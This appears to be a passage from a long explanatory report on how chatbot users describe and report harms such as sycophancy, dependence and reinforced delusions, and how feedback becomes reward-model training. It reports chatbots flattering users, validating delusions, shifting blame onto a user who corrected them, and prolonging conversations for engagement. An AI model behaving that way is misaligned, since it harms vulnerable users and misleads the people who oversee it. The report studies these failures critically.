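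Asking also helps in deciding whether to adopt a warmer style. Suppose a warmer style undoes one unit of harm if the cause was bluntness, adds one unit if it was over-agreement, and otherwise makes no difference. Before she answers, the expected benefit of the change is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it looks worthwhile. After she answers, the expected benefit is about 0.15 − 0.62, or roughly −0.5, so the change looks harmful.

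The assumption that every cause produces the complaint equally often was also optimistic. People often enjoy over-agreement, so they are probably less likely to complain about it. If it produced this complaint only a quarter as often as the other causes, the complaint alone would lower its probability from 0.2 to about 0.06. After the same follow-up answer, over-agreement and bluntness would each have a probability of about 0.29. A system will therefore overestimate how much it has learned unless it allows for who complains, in which case it may need to ask more than one question.

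In real use, the company would have to estimate these likelihoods. To do that, it would need past complaints whose causes someone had established in another way, such as by reading the conversations and talking to the people who complained.

### How much a remark narrows things down

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. They built programs that infer what a person values from whatever the person says. They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player steered a robot for eight seconds at a time and collected coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The other player, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth and sent messages after each round.

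Two of the programs split each remark into a sentiment ζ, a number for how positive or negative it is, and a target f, a list of how far the remark concerns each feature of the game. They then assume that

ζ ~ N(fᵀw, σ²)

Here w is the list of values the teacher places on the features, and σ² allows for noise. So the sentiment of a remark should roughly equal the total value of the things it is about, and the program estimates the w that best fits all the remarks so far.

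A remark's target depends on what kind of remark it is. "Not a good move" is evaluative, and its target is everything the robot has just collected. "Top left would have been better" is imperative, and its target is whatever was in that corner. "I think Yellow is bad" is descriptive, and its target is the colour yellow.

An evaluative remark leaves a lot open. Suppose the robot has collected two pink squares and three yellow circles, and the program scores the teacher's grumble at −4 (the numbers are again invented). All it learns is that

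0.4 × (value of pink squares) + 0.6 × (value of yellow circles) ≈ −4

A complaint about a mixture of pink squares and yellow circles fits if both are worth −4, but also if pink squares are worth 5 and yellow circles −10. A program with no prior information about the shapes will lower its estimates for both, even if the teacher likes pink squares. Further remarks about other mixtures would gradually help it distinguish the value of each shape.

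"Talking to you made me feel worse" is an evaluative remark about an entire conversation. The researchers had listed the game's nine kinds of object in advance, but nobody has a list of the features of a conversation. Most users also won't repeat their complaint about hundreds of different conversations until the cause becomes clear.

Sumers and colleagues found evaluative remarks in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive ones in 34 per cent and imperative ones in 6 per cent. Teachers described more when the learner was doing badly and moved to simple praise as scores improved. This is encouraging because it suggests that people explain themselves when something is going wrong, but these teachers could see the right answer on their screens.

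The most successful program used two additional assumptions about how people talk. It treated a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as approval and anything the teacher left out as unimportant. With live teachers it reached 42.8 per cent of the maximum score, close to the 44.3 per cent of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. A version without these assumptions reached 34.7 per cent. In a separate test, the better program scored 58.2 per cent when it learned only from descriptive remarks and 50.4 per cent when it learned only from evaluative ones.

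Those assumptions suit a cooperative game better than a complaint about harm. If a user writes "that thing you said about my husband", the neutral wording probably doesn't signal approval. And someone who complains only about the chatbot's tone may have left out the bad advice because they still believe it. The researchers also trained a neural network on the recorded games. It misread descriptive remarks with negative sentiment, the kind a user makes when a complaint names what was wrong, because it had seen so few of them.

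More recent robotics research combines language with other evidence. *Masked IRL* (2025) notes that many different sets of values can explain the same demonstration of a task, and concludes that neither demonstrations nor language is enough alone. It uses a language model to work out which parts of the scene an instruction concerns, and uses the demonstration to interpret unclear instructions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses language to learn which features matter and demonstrations to learn what the person prefers. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks about features on which the demonstrations give little information, to tell whether the person doesn't care about a feature or just never had occasion to show that they do.

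For a chatbot, the equivalent of a demonstration would be the woman writing the reply she had wanted. She may not be able to write it. She may have spent the evening asking about her sister because she didn't know what a wise friend would say.

### When people lack the words

A person can also fail to explain a harm because the language has no word for it yet. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this problem hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or get others to understand it, because unequal power has kept people like them from shaping shared concepts.

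Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment. In 1974 Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell University, heard her students describe their jobs and realised that every one of them had quit or been fired because of men's behaviour. The women knew what had happened to them and had acted on it, but without a common name for it, each had only her own story about an unpleasant boss. Farley's phrase "sexual harassment" let women recognise these stories as cases of the same thing and made the wrong easier to report. Fricker argues that this gap in vocabulary existed because men dominated law, journalism and publishing, which produce much of the language for public wrongs.

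Users of chatbots face a similar gap. Many have felt that a chatbot's constant approval was doing them no good, but "sycophancy" in this sense was researchers' jargon until recently. Not every such gap is an injustice in Fricker's sense, though. Chatbots are new, and new experiences often lack names for a while, even among the powerful. The charge is stronger for people who already struggle to be heard, such as those with a psychiatric diagnosis. They also face what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which listeners believe someone less because of prejudice about who they are. If a man with bipolar disorder says that a chatbot fed his delusions, some listeners will attribute the whole story to his illness.

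In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, Turgut (2025) tried to design a feedback form for people in this position. The thesis deals with chatbots that misdescribe marginalised groups, using people with ADHD as its example. Turgut argues that a simple flag won't help much, because a person who lacks the concepts may not recognise the injustice, and the developers who receive the flag won't know what an accurate description would be.

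Turgut's form therefore starts with guiding questions that move from general reflection to specifics. Next it lists categories of inaccuracy, each with an example, and users can choose several, none or "other". They can then select a passage of the chatbot's answer and rewrite it, or supply a better source. The proposed workflow would pair the original answer, labelled worse, with the rewritten one, labelled better, for training.

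Eight people with ADHD tried Turgut's form and a baseline form modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All eight found Turgut's form easier for pointing out inaccurate terms, seven for stereotypes and six for missing diversity of experience. With the baseline, they tended to write that something was stereotypical, while with Turgut's form they tended to say what an accurate description would be.

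However, some participants weren't sure of the correct answer and wanted a way to say that something was off without fixing it. One missed a free text box, and another used the editing field as if it were one. Some thought the subtler of the two sample errors was too minor to report. Guiding questions only partly solve these participants' problem, because participants must still supply the knowledge whose absence the form is meant to address. The form also works on one answer at a time, although according to the thesis this kind of injustice builds up over many answers.

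The study was small, and Turgut coded the responses alone and didn't train a model on the results. The participants commented on sample texts, one of them deliberately inaccurate, rather than on anything that had happened to them. So the experiment supports the claim that guidance makes feedback more specific, but it didn't test whether guidance would help someone describe a harm they can't yet name.

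### How people describe harm on Reddit

People who aren't given a form describe harm in terms borrowed from elsewhere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) and *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) draw on the same 3,600 posts and roughly 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with millions of members. The posts and comments date from the second half of 2025. Because the studies share this data, they are two readings of the same evidence. The researchers reworded all quotations to protect the users quoted.

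Several posts show how the same complaint could call for opposite changes. One user with health anxiety asked ChatGPT for figures about illnesses, which it supplied without question, and the user's anxiety spiralled. Another had come to see ChatGPT as the mother they never had, and was distraught when it stopped giving compliments after an update. Either could have written "Talking to you made me feel worse". The second user was upset because the chatbot had become less warm, but a warmer one might have harmed the first user further.

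Some users worked out what was wrong by giving ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object, asking it the same question from different angles, or asking another chatbot. Users who do this can make far more specific complaints, because they can name the fault (it agrees with everything) and the standard (a good adviser would have objected to that idea).

Noshin and Sultana sort the concerns into five groups: delusions, addiction, reliance on ChatGPT for unsupervised psychological support, stories that ChatGPT takes in a new direction, and blame that it shifts onto the user. As an example of a redirected story, they cite someone who wanted help with an email dismissing a colleague and got a draft that made the colleague a villain. As an example of shifted blame, they describe a user who corrected a factual mistake and found ChatGPT twisting their words and repeatedly sending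 links to a mental health crisis line. ChatGPT admitted the error only after the user had checked it with Gemini. The researchers say that blame-shifting has received remarkably little study. It matters for feedback because people who are repeatedly told that they misunderstood may start to doubt their own complaints.

Many of the accounts in the second study are about someone other than the writer. People wrote about a friend who thought she was writing code that would change the world, a partner who sent ChatGPT photographs of his meals for approval, and a mother who had become hostile to any disagreement. The writers saw a change that the person concerned apparently couldn't or wouldn't describe as harm.

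These posts are better evidence of the range of complaints than of how common each one is. The researchers searched with 73 terms drawn from academic papers, mostly variants of "sycophancy" and related words but also "letter", "somewhat" and "preprint". This search favours users who share the researchers' vocabulary and is likely to miss those with no words for what happened. Using word lists, the researchers estimated that 9.46 per cent of discussions expressed serious concerns about sycophancy and 9.96 per cent expressed positive feelings about it or similar behaviour. Word lists can't be used to identify reliably what a feeling is about, so the closeness of these figures is weak evidence of whether users on the whole welcome flattery.

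### What raters could agree on in 185 reports

Brooks's support group, the Human Line, collects accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) analyses the responses sent between August 2025 and early February 2026. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 95 first-hand reports and 90 second-hand ones, the latter mostly from close relatives and partners. The group's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and two other authors receive OpenAI funding for unrelated mental health research.

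Pairs of raters with clinical experience marked each item, such as delusions or job loss, as "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" or "explicitly absent" in each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. This separates reports that don't mention suicidal thoughts from reports that explicitly deny them, a difference that a checkbox usually doesn't record. The published percentages count only items marked "present". Delusional beliefs were present in 55 per cent of reports, and in about half of these the chatbot had validated those beliefs.

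Relatives and friends described isolation in 84 per cent of their reports, while users described it in 31 per cent of theirs. Relatives and friends also more often reported loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise their beliefs as false or themselves as ill (60 per cent against 22). Users wrote more about their own experience and the chatbot's behaviour. They described compulsive use in 21 per cent of their reports, against 4 per cent of those from relatives and friends, and described the chatbot encouraging harm in 21 per cent, against 1 per cent.

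The two sets of reports may differ partly because families see the consequences while users see the cause. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight are less able to report it. But the two sets are also about different people, and families may write mainly about the worst cases. The second-hand form also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and its list of harms to tick included "Delusions" and "Psychosis", so some of what relatives reported may reflect the form's wording.

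The researchers measured how well the raters agreed with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of reports on which two raters agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| What the raters looked for | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
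| Self-harm | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Loss of sleep | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| New mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Raw agreement between raters can mislead when few reports mention a harm. For harm to others, raters agreed on 93.5 per cent of reports, but the kappa of 0.27 implies that they would have agreed on about 91 per cent by chance. That kappa is also uncertain, because only five reports were finally marked as mentioning harm to others. The paper's main text gives a kappa range of 0.44 to 0.80 for symptoms, beliefs and chatbot behaviour, but leaves out harms and outcomes, for which kappa ranges from 0.27 to 1.

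All these figures compare two raters reading the same report, before the third stepped in. They don't show whether either rater understood the report as its writer meant it, or whether the events happened as described, since two raters can agree and both be wrong.

Agreement was generally higher on concrete events than on matters of interpretation, although agreement on divorce, at 0.56, was little higher than on delusions. Trained readers with time to spare often disagreed about whether a report said that the chatbot had validated a belief or encouraged harm, and a developer would need to know at least that much before changing the chatbot.

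### What a vague account is still good for

Companies should not replace free text with a list of precise options, because a list can only contain harms that somebody has already thought of. Noshin and Sultana had no ready-made category for a chatbot that blames users for its own mistakes, and found one by reading what people wrote. On an ordinary form, those users would have had to tick "incorrect" or "rude", neither of which would have described the problem.

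The worked example has the same defect. It divided all the probability among four causes, so no answer could have pointed to a fifth. Suppose we set aside 0.05 for "something else" and share the other 0.95 among the four. The woman then adds that the chatbot kept telling her she had misunderstood it. If this remark has a likelihood of 0.02 under each of the four causes and 0.6 under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises from 0.05 to about 0.61. The reader still can't name the cause but has good reason to look for it.

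That inference relied on a specific detail. "Talking to you made me feel worse" has none, and if a user sends only that, a short list of options might well yield more information. So the reply is right about accounts that are vague about the cause but describe what happened, and much weaker for accounts that only express a feeling. Even a bare complaint can be useful if the company knows when the person sent it and which conversation it was about. In the 185 reports, most harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the sycophantic GPT-4o update came in April, though they point out that more people were using chatbots by then, and fewer than half of the reports gave a date.

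Free text also has the advantage that people can reread it when they know more. Most support staff in 2024 would have made little of a complaint that a chatbot was "weirdly nice", but someone who knows about sycophancy could now recognise it in that description. Going back to a thumbs down from the same day would reveal nothing new. However, a company can only reread old complaints if it keeps them, and they may contain some of the most private things a person has ever written.

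## What feedback buttons and forms let people say

Someone who can describe a harm still needs somewhere to put the description. Chatbot companies offer several places, and many of them keep only part of what a person has to say. Take this invented account from a man who has come to depend on a chatbot:

> I started using this in March to plan meals after my divorce. Now I talk to it until two or three most nights, and I've stopped ringing my friends. Last night I said I should sleep and it asked me another question. I want it to let me go when I say that, without being colder with me.

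He explains how the problem grew, how it harms him, which reply made it worse and what he would like instead. The table shows what the company would receive if he used each channel as fully as he could.

| Channel | What he enters | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | One press, under the question that kept him up | He disliked that reply |
| List of reasons | "Unsafe", or whatever comes closest | He disliked the reply and thought it unsafe |
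| Text box after a rating | All five sentences | His whole account, as a comment on one reply |
| Choice between two answers | The answer that bothers him less | He preferred one answer to the other |
| Report of harmful content | A category, a link and a description | Perhaps his whole account, as a suspected breach of the rules |
| Support message | All five sentences | His whole account, with an address for a reply |

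### What the companies offer

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all have a thumbs-down button under each reply, and pressing it may give the company more than a rating. When a Claude user presses either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training*. Someone reading that conversation could find the moment when the man tried to leave. But it would cover only one night, and his trouble is that he does this most nights. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it. That protects his privacy, but it probably makes it harder to connect his ratings from different nights or to write back to him.

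After giving a thumbs down, users usually see a list of reasons. On ChatGPT, they can tap "Select an issue" and then choose "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. Gemini's reasons include "Offensive / Unsafe", and users can add text, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Claude's form has a menu of issue types and a field for what was unsatisfying, according to a third-party walkthrough, Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*. A list helps only if it includes the right reason, and our man might not think of a friendly question as unsafe. If he did choose that reason, his complaint could be counted with complaints about slurs and dangerous instructions.

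The text box has room for everything he wrote, but the company receives it as a comment on the last reply. Someone who sees only that reply and the comment may wonder what is wrong with asking a question.

ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which is better. This choice could harm a user who is trying to end a conversation. Suppose he says goodnight, and one reply is "Sleep well! Shall we plan breakfast first?" while the other is "Before you go, how was the call with your lawyer?" If he picks the one he minds less, the company now has a record of him preferring an answer that kept him talking.

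Reports of harmful content use a different standard from the other channels. OpenAI's page invites reports of material that may break its terms of use or the law. Mistral AI, the French company that makes the chatbot Le Chat, has users choose a category such as violence or terrorism, paste a link to the conversation and describe what the content shows. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* advises anyone who is unsure to pick the closest category. These reports suit cases where the words themselves are the problem, such as instructions for self-harm. The chatbot's question to the man in our example breaks no obvious rule, and the harm comes from the effect of months of such questions on his life.

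The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's form for users in the European Union in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They then reported the 20 worst replies one by one. Two weeks later, OpenAI had answered only one report, without saying which, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Staff may have read the other 19 without replying. To report the same replies, a real child would have had to split two conversations into 20 complaints, and someone who read only one complaint would not have known that the same girl had received the other 19 replies.

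People other than the user can report some conversations. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says that people can do this without signing in, so our man's sister could report his conversation if he shared a link to it. In Australia, Claude users can also complain on a separate form or to the eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator, according to Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026). Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the owner of a workplace account can turn off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for everyone on it.

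A message to the company preserves the most of a user's account and lets the company ask follow-up questions. But Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people to email safety issues "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". That is reasonable to ask of someone who has found a prompt that gets past a safeguard, but nobody can replicate harm that developed over seven months of a man's evenings. At OpenAI, the first reader may be another chatbot, as Allan Brooks found. One user complained in *OpenAI Chatbot closes conversations*, a post on the company's forum, that the support chatbot asked for more information and then ended the conversation before they could give it.

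### What ChatGPT's design encourages

Many people press only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, even when a text box is available. One possible explanation involves affordances, the actions that an object makes possible, easy or awkward for a particular person. A door handle affords pulling, but less so to someone whose arms are full. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term to describe what an environment offers an animal, and designers later applied it to technology.

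In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) analyzed ChatGPT's feedback features using a framework by Jenny Davis, in which a design can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. How strongly it does so depends on whether people notice the feature, can use it, and have the social standing to do so.

Researchers surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruited through social media, forums for AI enthusiasts and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About 84 per cent had given feedback through the interface, but the researchers were looking for such people, so the figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT users in general. The survey is more useful for comparing feedback methods. Thumbs were the most common, at 76 per cent, followed by rating a regenerated answer, at 63 per cent. Only 29 per cent had written anything in the text box.

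The respondents were mostly young men, and 41 per cent had used AI or data science tools more than casually before ChatGPT. Those who had were somewhat more likely to write comments. Among the few who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how ChatGPT handled their particular use, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, however, it said it wanted to hear about harmful outputs and new risks, and it ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits for such reports.

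Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the interface encouraged quick ratings and comments on performance. It discouraged discussion among users and feedback from groups, since each person rated alone and could not see anyone else's comments. People had to use ChatGPT before they could comment on it, which excluded everyone it affected indirectly. Users also could not revise their feedback in hindsight, so someone who regretted a thumbs up a month later could not take it back.

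The interface makes clear that people rated alone. The survey shows less clearly whether the design made them care about performance, because it didn't compare this interface with another. The 2023 comment window already had a checkbox for harm, and people still wrote mostly about bugs and quality. They also used ChatGPT mostly for factual questions, drafting and research, so they may have been thinking about performance regardless of the design. The survey also relied on people's memories of their motives, and the researchers never saw the comments themselves.

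By May 2024, the interface had also changed. Users who pressed thumbs down saw a list of reasons instead of an empty box, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers to choose between. Cooper and Zafiroglu saw this as a narrowing from free writing towards data that a company can process easily. In 2026, users can report harm through "Safety or Legal concern", which is a clearer place for it than the interface had in 2023, and people can report shared conversations without signing in. A person still reports one conversation or reply at a time, without seeing whether others have had the same experience. People who compare their experiences do so elsewhere, on Reddit or in groups like the Human Line.

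### Why people say so little when they have the room

A bigger text box would help only if people filled it in. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at why people often don't. (This is a different Sharma from the one who led the study of Claude's ratings.) The researchers studied the feedback people type in reply to a chatbot, where no buttons or categories limit what they can say.

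The researchers interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven used chatbots for involved work such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, used them mainly for things like medical questions, clothing recommendations and language learning. The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which are to be relevant, truthful and clear and to give the right amount of information. They marked where the chatbot or the person had broken a maxim, and identified four barriers to good feedback.

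- **Common ground:** The chatbot drifts away from the task, and the person gives up or starts a new chat.
- **Verifiability:** The chatbot invents facts or sources, and the person gets tired of checking and accepts work they have barely read.
- **Communication:** The chatbot apologises or repeats itself when it should ask what the person means, and the person can't put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness:** The chatbot does too much or too little, and the person types something like "try again".

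Users' and chatbots' failures make each other worse. One participant said they probably wouldn't retry a task that had taken seven prompts in the past. All five less experienced users tended to give up because they hadn't realised they could tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer. One of them said ChatGPT "never asked me to".

The team then built FeedbackGPT, a ChatGPT-like interface with seven extra tools. Users could highlight a passage, mark it as good or bad and attach a comment. They could undo a step, save instructions for reuse, compare two versions side by side, and get an explanation of how the model had interpreted their feedback. Before sending a message, they could get advice on making it more specific or open a "huddle", a side panel where short questions from the model helped them turn a vague reaction into a request. The team did not change the underlying model, GPT-4o.

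Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on a piece of writing with each. They chose from a fellowship application, a plan for improving their neighbourhood and a recruitment pitch, which all needed details only they could supply. The researchers coded every message in which a participant evaluated or corrected the chatbot's work.

| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
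|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

Participants felt that FeedbackGPT had helped them express themselves, but the difference in clarity was not statistically significant. The other three differences were significant. Participants also said that it made giving feedback easier, but they rated their productivity and the finished writing almost identically with and without FeedbackGPT. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

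Some of the improvement may come from how the tools work. A comment on a highlighted sentence is almost by definition specific about what to change. The software also added the highlighted passage to the user's message, so if the character count included it, people may have written less than the figures suggest. The researchers also used length to measure whether feedback was "progressive", meaning that it guides a series of revisions, but a long message isn't necessarily more progressive than a short one. Still, pointing at something spares people from having to describe it, and one participant said this felt more like working with a person.

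Participants in the experiment did writing tasks with a goal that both sides knew from the start, and none of them was reporting distress. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues treat leaving a conversation or starting again as a breakdown because work is left unfinished, but for our man, leaving is the goal. A tool that kept him refining his feedback until the conversation improved could work as it did in the experiment and still make his dependence worse.

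The communication barrier probably carries over. People working on a recruitment pitch often can't explain what is wrong with a paragraph, and explaining what is wrong with an ongoing relationship with a chatbot is unlikely to be easier. The finding about less experienced users may matter even more, because a better form won't help anyone who doesn't know they can give feedback.

### What the design guidebooks recommend

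Google and Microsoft both publish advice for people who design AI products. Google's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of its People + AI Guidebook, describes two uses for the feedback people give on purpose. A team can read it for themes and change the product, or the company can feed it directly into the model. For the second use, the chapter says that both users and the system should be able to interpret the feedback. It recommends options that don't overlap and cover everything useful, and it presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a good choice because they are unambiguous ("'meh' isn't very actionable").

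A thumbs up or thumbs down shows clearly only whether the feedback is positive or negative. It leaves the cause at least as unclear as "Talking to you made me feel worse" does. The chapter gives an example from another product, where someone may want more videos about parenthood but the model registers a preference for a particular creator. Google advises companies to research what people think they are influencing. For a chatbot, that would mean asking users what they expect to happen when they press thumbs down after a bad night.

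Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, on reporting inappropriate content, covers buttons, lists of reasons and free text. It suggests giving priority to reports of inappropriate output. It also warns that software may not be able to interpret free text, and tells companies to set up a process for interpreting it and using it to improve the system. For someone reporting harm, this is the most important advice in either guide, because without such a process nobody uses what they write.

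The companies' help pages give little information on this point. According to OpenAI's page, its Model Quality team may review "reported domains and other content" and may apply filters so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on unreliable sources. That would help with a false health claim from a bad website, but it isn't clear who would read a complaint about dependence or what they could do about it. Microsoft's warning is also dated, since a language model can now sort thousands of comments in an afternoon. The harder question now is whether the model interprets them correctly, and a company can overlook such errors more easily than a backlog of unread comments.

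Microsoft also has a good reason not to act automatically on whatever users flag. Some people find pictures of same-sex couples offensive, and a system that learned from their reports would become more prejudiced. So somebody has to judge the reports, and a flag without an explanation gives them very little information. The man's five sentences would let a reader see why he objected and decide whether his objection was reasonable.

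Both companies recommend telling people what their feedback will do. Google's chapter gives examples from a running app, ranging from "Thanks for your feedback" to "We've updated your recommendations. Take a look". A chatbot company can't honestly say the latter if the change has to wait for a new model, but it could say which team will read the report and whether the person will hear back. Even basic acknowledgment seems to be missing when a reply doesn't identify the report it answers, as happened in CCDH's test.

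Google also advises letting people change or erase earlier feedback. For someone who enjoyed a chatbot at first but regretted it months later, that would be an improvement on what Cooper and Zafiroglu found in 2023.

Microsoft's *Encourage granular feedback* would have people rate individual recommendations, and Pattern 15C is for outputs that people can judge one at a time. Both work well for a song or a picture, but not for harm that develops over months. A man could rate every reply on its merits, give each one a thumbs up, and never report that he had become dependent on the system. More careful buttons wouldn't fix this, because he needs a place to comment on his months of use as a whole.

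### Asking more of people who are already struggling

Companies should be cautious about asking for more feedback, because longer forms are hardest for the people with the least energy to complete them. The participants who found FeedbackGPT burdensome were volunteers from technology companies and universities, writing about their own plans in a session of about an hour. Someone who is awake at three in the morning and ashamed of how much time they have spent talking to a machine may tap one button or give no feedback at all.

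The effort required also affects which accounts a company sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are in our man's position. 200 of them might press a ChatGPT button labelled "I'm using this more than I want to", while 10 might finish a ten-minute form. The button presses would show roughly how common the problem is and whether it grew after an update. The forms could explain why it happens, though they would come from the calmest and most articulate people in the group, whose reasons may not be typical. A company with only the form might think the problem was rare. If it had only the button, it could easily respond by making the chatbot colder, which our man specifically didn't want.

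A company needs both buttons and a text box. One tap could be enough to register the problem, with an invitation to say more then or later. A button labeled "I'm using this more than I want to" takes no longer to press than a thumbs down and gives the company far more information. Users would still need the text box to report harms that nobody has thought of yet.

A huddle like FeedbackGPT's could help people put the harm into words, since the model would ask one short question at a time. But for someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot, it would mean more chatting at an especially bad time. A chatbot that tends to agree with people might also lead him to write a fluent complaint about whatever he happened to mention first. An email from a person the next morning, with a question or two, would avoid most of these problems. However, it would cost more and require an email address, which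 anonymous feedback doesn't include.

Companies can also reduce the effort of reporting without asking for less information. Mistral requires a link, and Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce a safety problem. A distressed person may write several confused messages before a clear one, and Anthropic warns on its help page that it may stop processing notices from people who often submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. That rule is presumably meant to deal with abuse, and Anthropic promises a warning first. But someone who already doubts their own judgment could read it as a reason not to write.

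Much of what our man had to type was probably already in the company's records, including when he started, how late he stays up and what the chatbot said when he mentioned sleep. The records wouldn't show that he had stopped ringing his friends, or that he wanted the chatbot to let him go without becoming colder. A form that filled in the dates and times and left him to write those two things would take a minute. But to fill them in, the company would have to connect his conversations across seven months and show a stranger, or a piece of software, how he has been spending his nights. Some people would gladly accept that to avoid explaining themselves, and others would rather type it all out or keep it to themselves, so the company should ask permission before looking through their conversations.

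## How ratings become a reward

When a man who can't stop talking to his chatbot gives a thumbs down to the chatbot's question that kept him up, his rating doesn't change the model he is using. It can affect a later model, but only after the company stores the rating, selects it from millions of others, trains a reward model on the selected ratings, and uses that reward model to train the chatbot.

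Two papers from Meta describe these steps in unusual detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers versions of the Meta AI assistant trained on the heart reactions users leave on its replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

### From a click to a training set

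The company first has to decide which clicks to count. Han and colleagues compared how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down from a user's first day predicted whether that user would still be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise for thumbs up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and for thumbs down with 7 per cent lower odds. The team chose hearts, partly for this reason. That choice treats coming back as a sign of satisfaction, so it would count the man in our example as satisfied because he comes back most nights.

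Users left a heart on about one message in a thousand. The team built a training set of a million replies and over-represented replies with hearts so that they made up a tenth of it. They labeled every other reply 0, whether the user had hated it, been harmed by it or not reacted.

Nie and colleagues then removed conversations that failed privacy and safety checks, thinned out near-duplicates, and adjusted the mix so that no single character accounted for more than 3 per cent of it. These precautions are sensible, but a safety filter could also remove conversations in which somebody was in trouble, and thinning out duplicates makes a common complaint look rarer than it is.

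The team also trained small models to predict what users would do after a reply: continue within ten minutes, leave a heart, press thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment. For most of these models, the correct answer was 1 if the user did it and 0 if not. Under this scheme, the man's five sentences would be recorded as a 1. The team used only two of the predictions, continuing and thumbs up, to help select training examples. Because the man answered the question that kept him up, it would count as a success on the first of these measures.

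### Fitting a reward model

The standard way to fit a reward model starts from comparisons, often by paid annotators who see two answers to the same conversation and pick one. It uses a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

x is the conversation so far, and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers. ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a person who has read x will prefer y₁ to y₂. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for how good answer y is in that conversation. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

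If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0.5. If y₁ scores 2 and y₂ scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so the reward model starts with poor estimates. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.73, and 1.31 if it gave that answer only 0.27. The procedure adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all the choices.

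The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns which answer people preferred, but not whether either was acceptable. It also learns these preferences imperfectly. The latest reward model that Nie and colleagues tested agreed with annotators 75 per cent of the time on saved conversations and 65 per cent of the time on live ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

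A reward model can be trained on heart reactions without comparisons between replies. Han and colleagues trained one to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, and used that probability as the reward. The model gave higher scores to farewells and warm, encouraging messages, and lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. It distinguished poorly between true and false answers.

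### Changing the chatbot

The last step is reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

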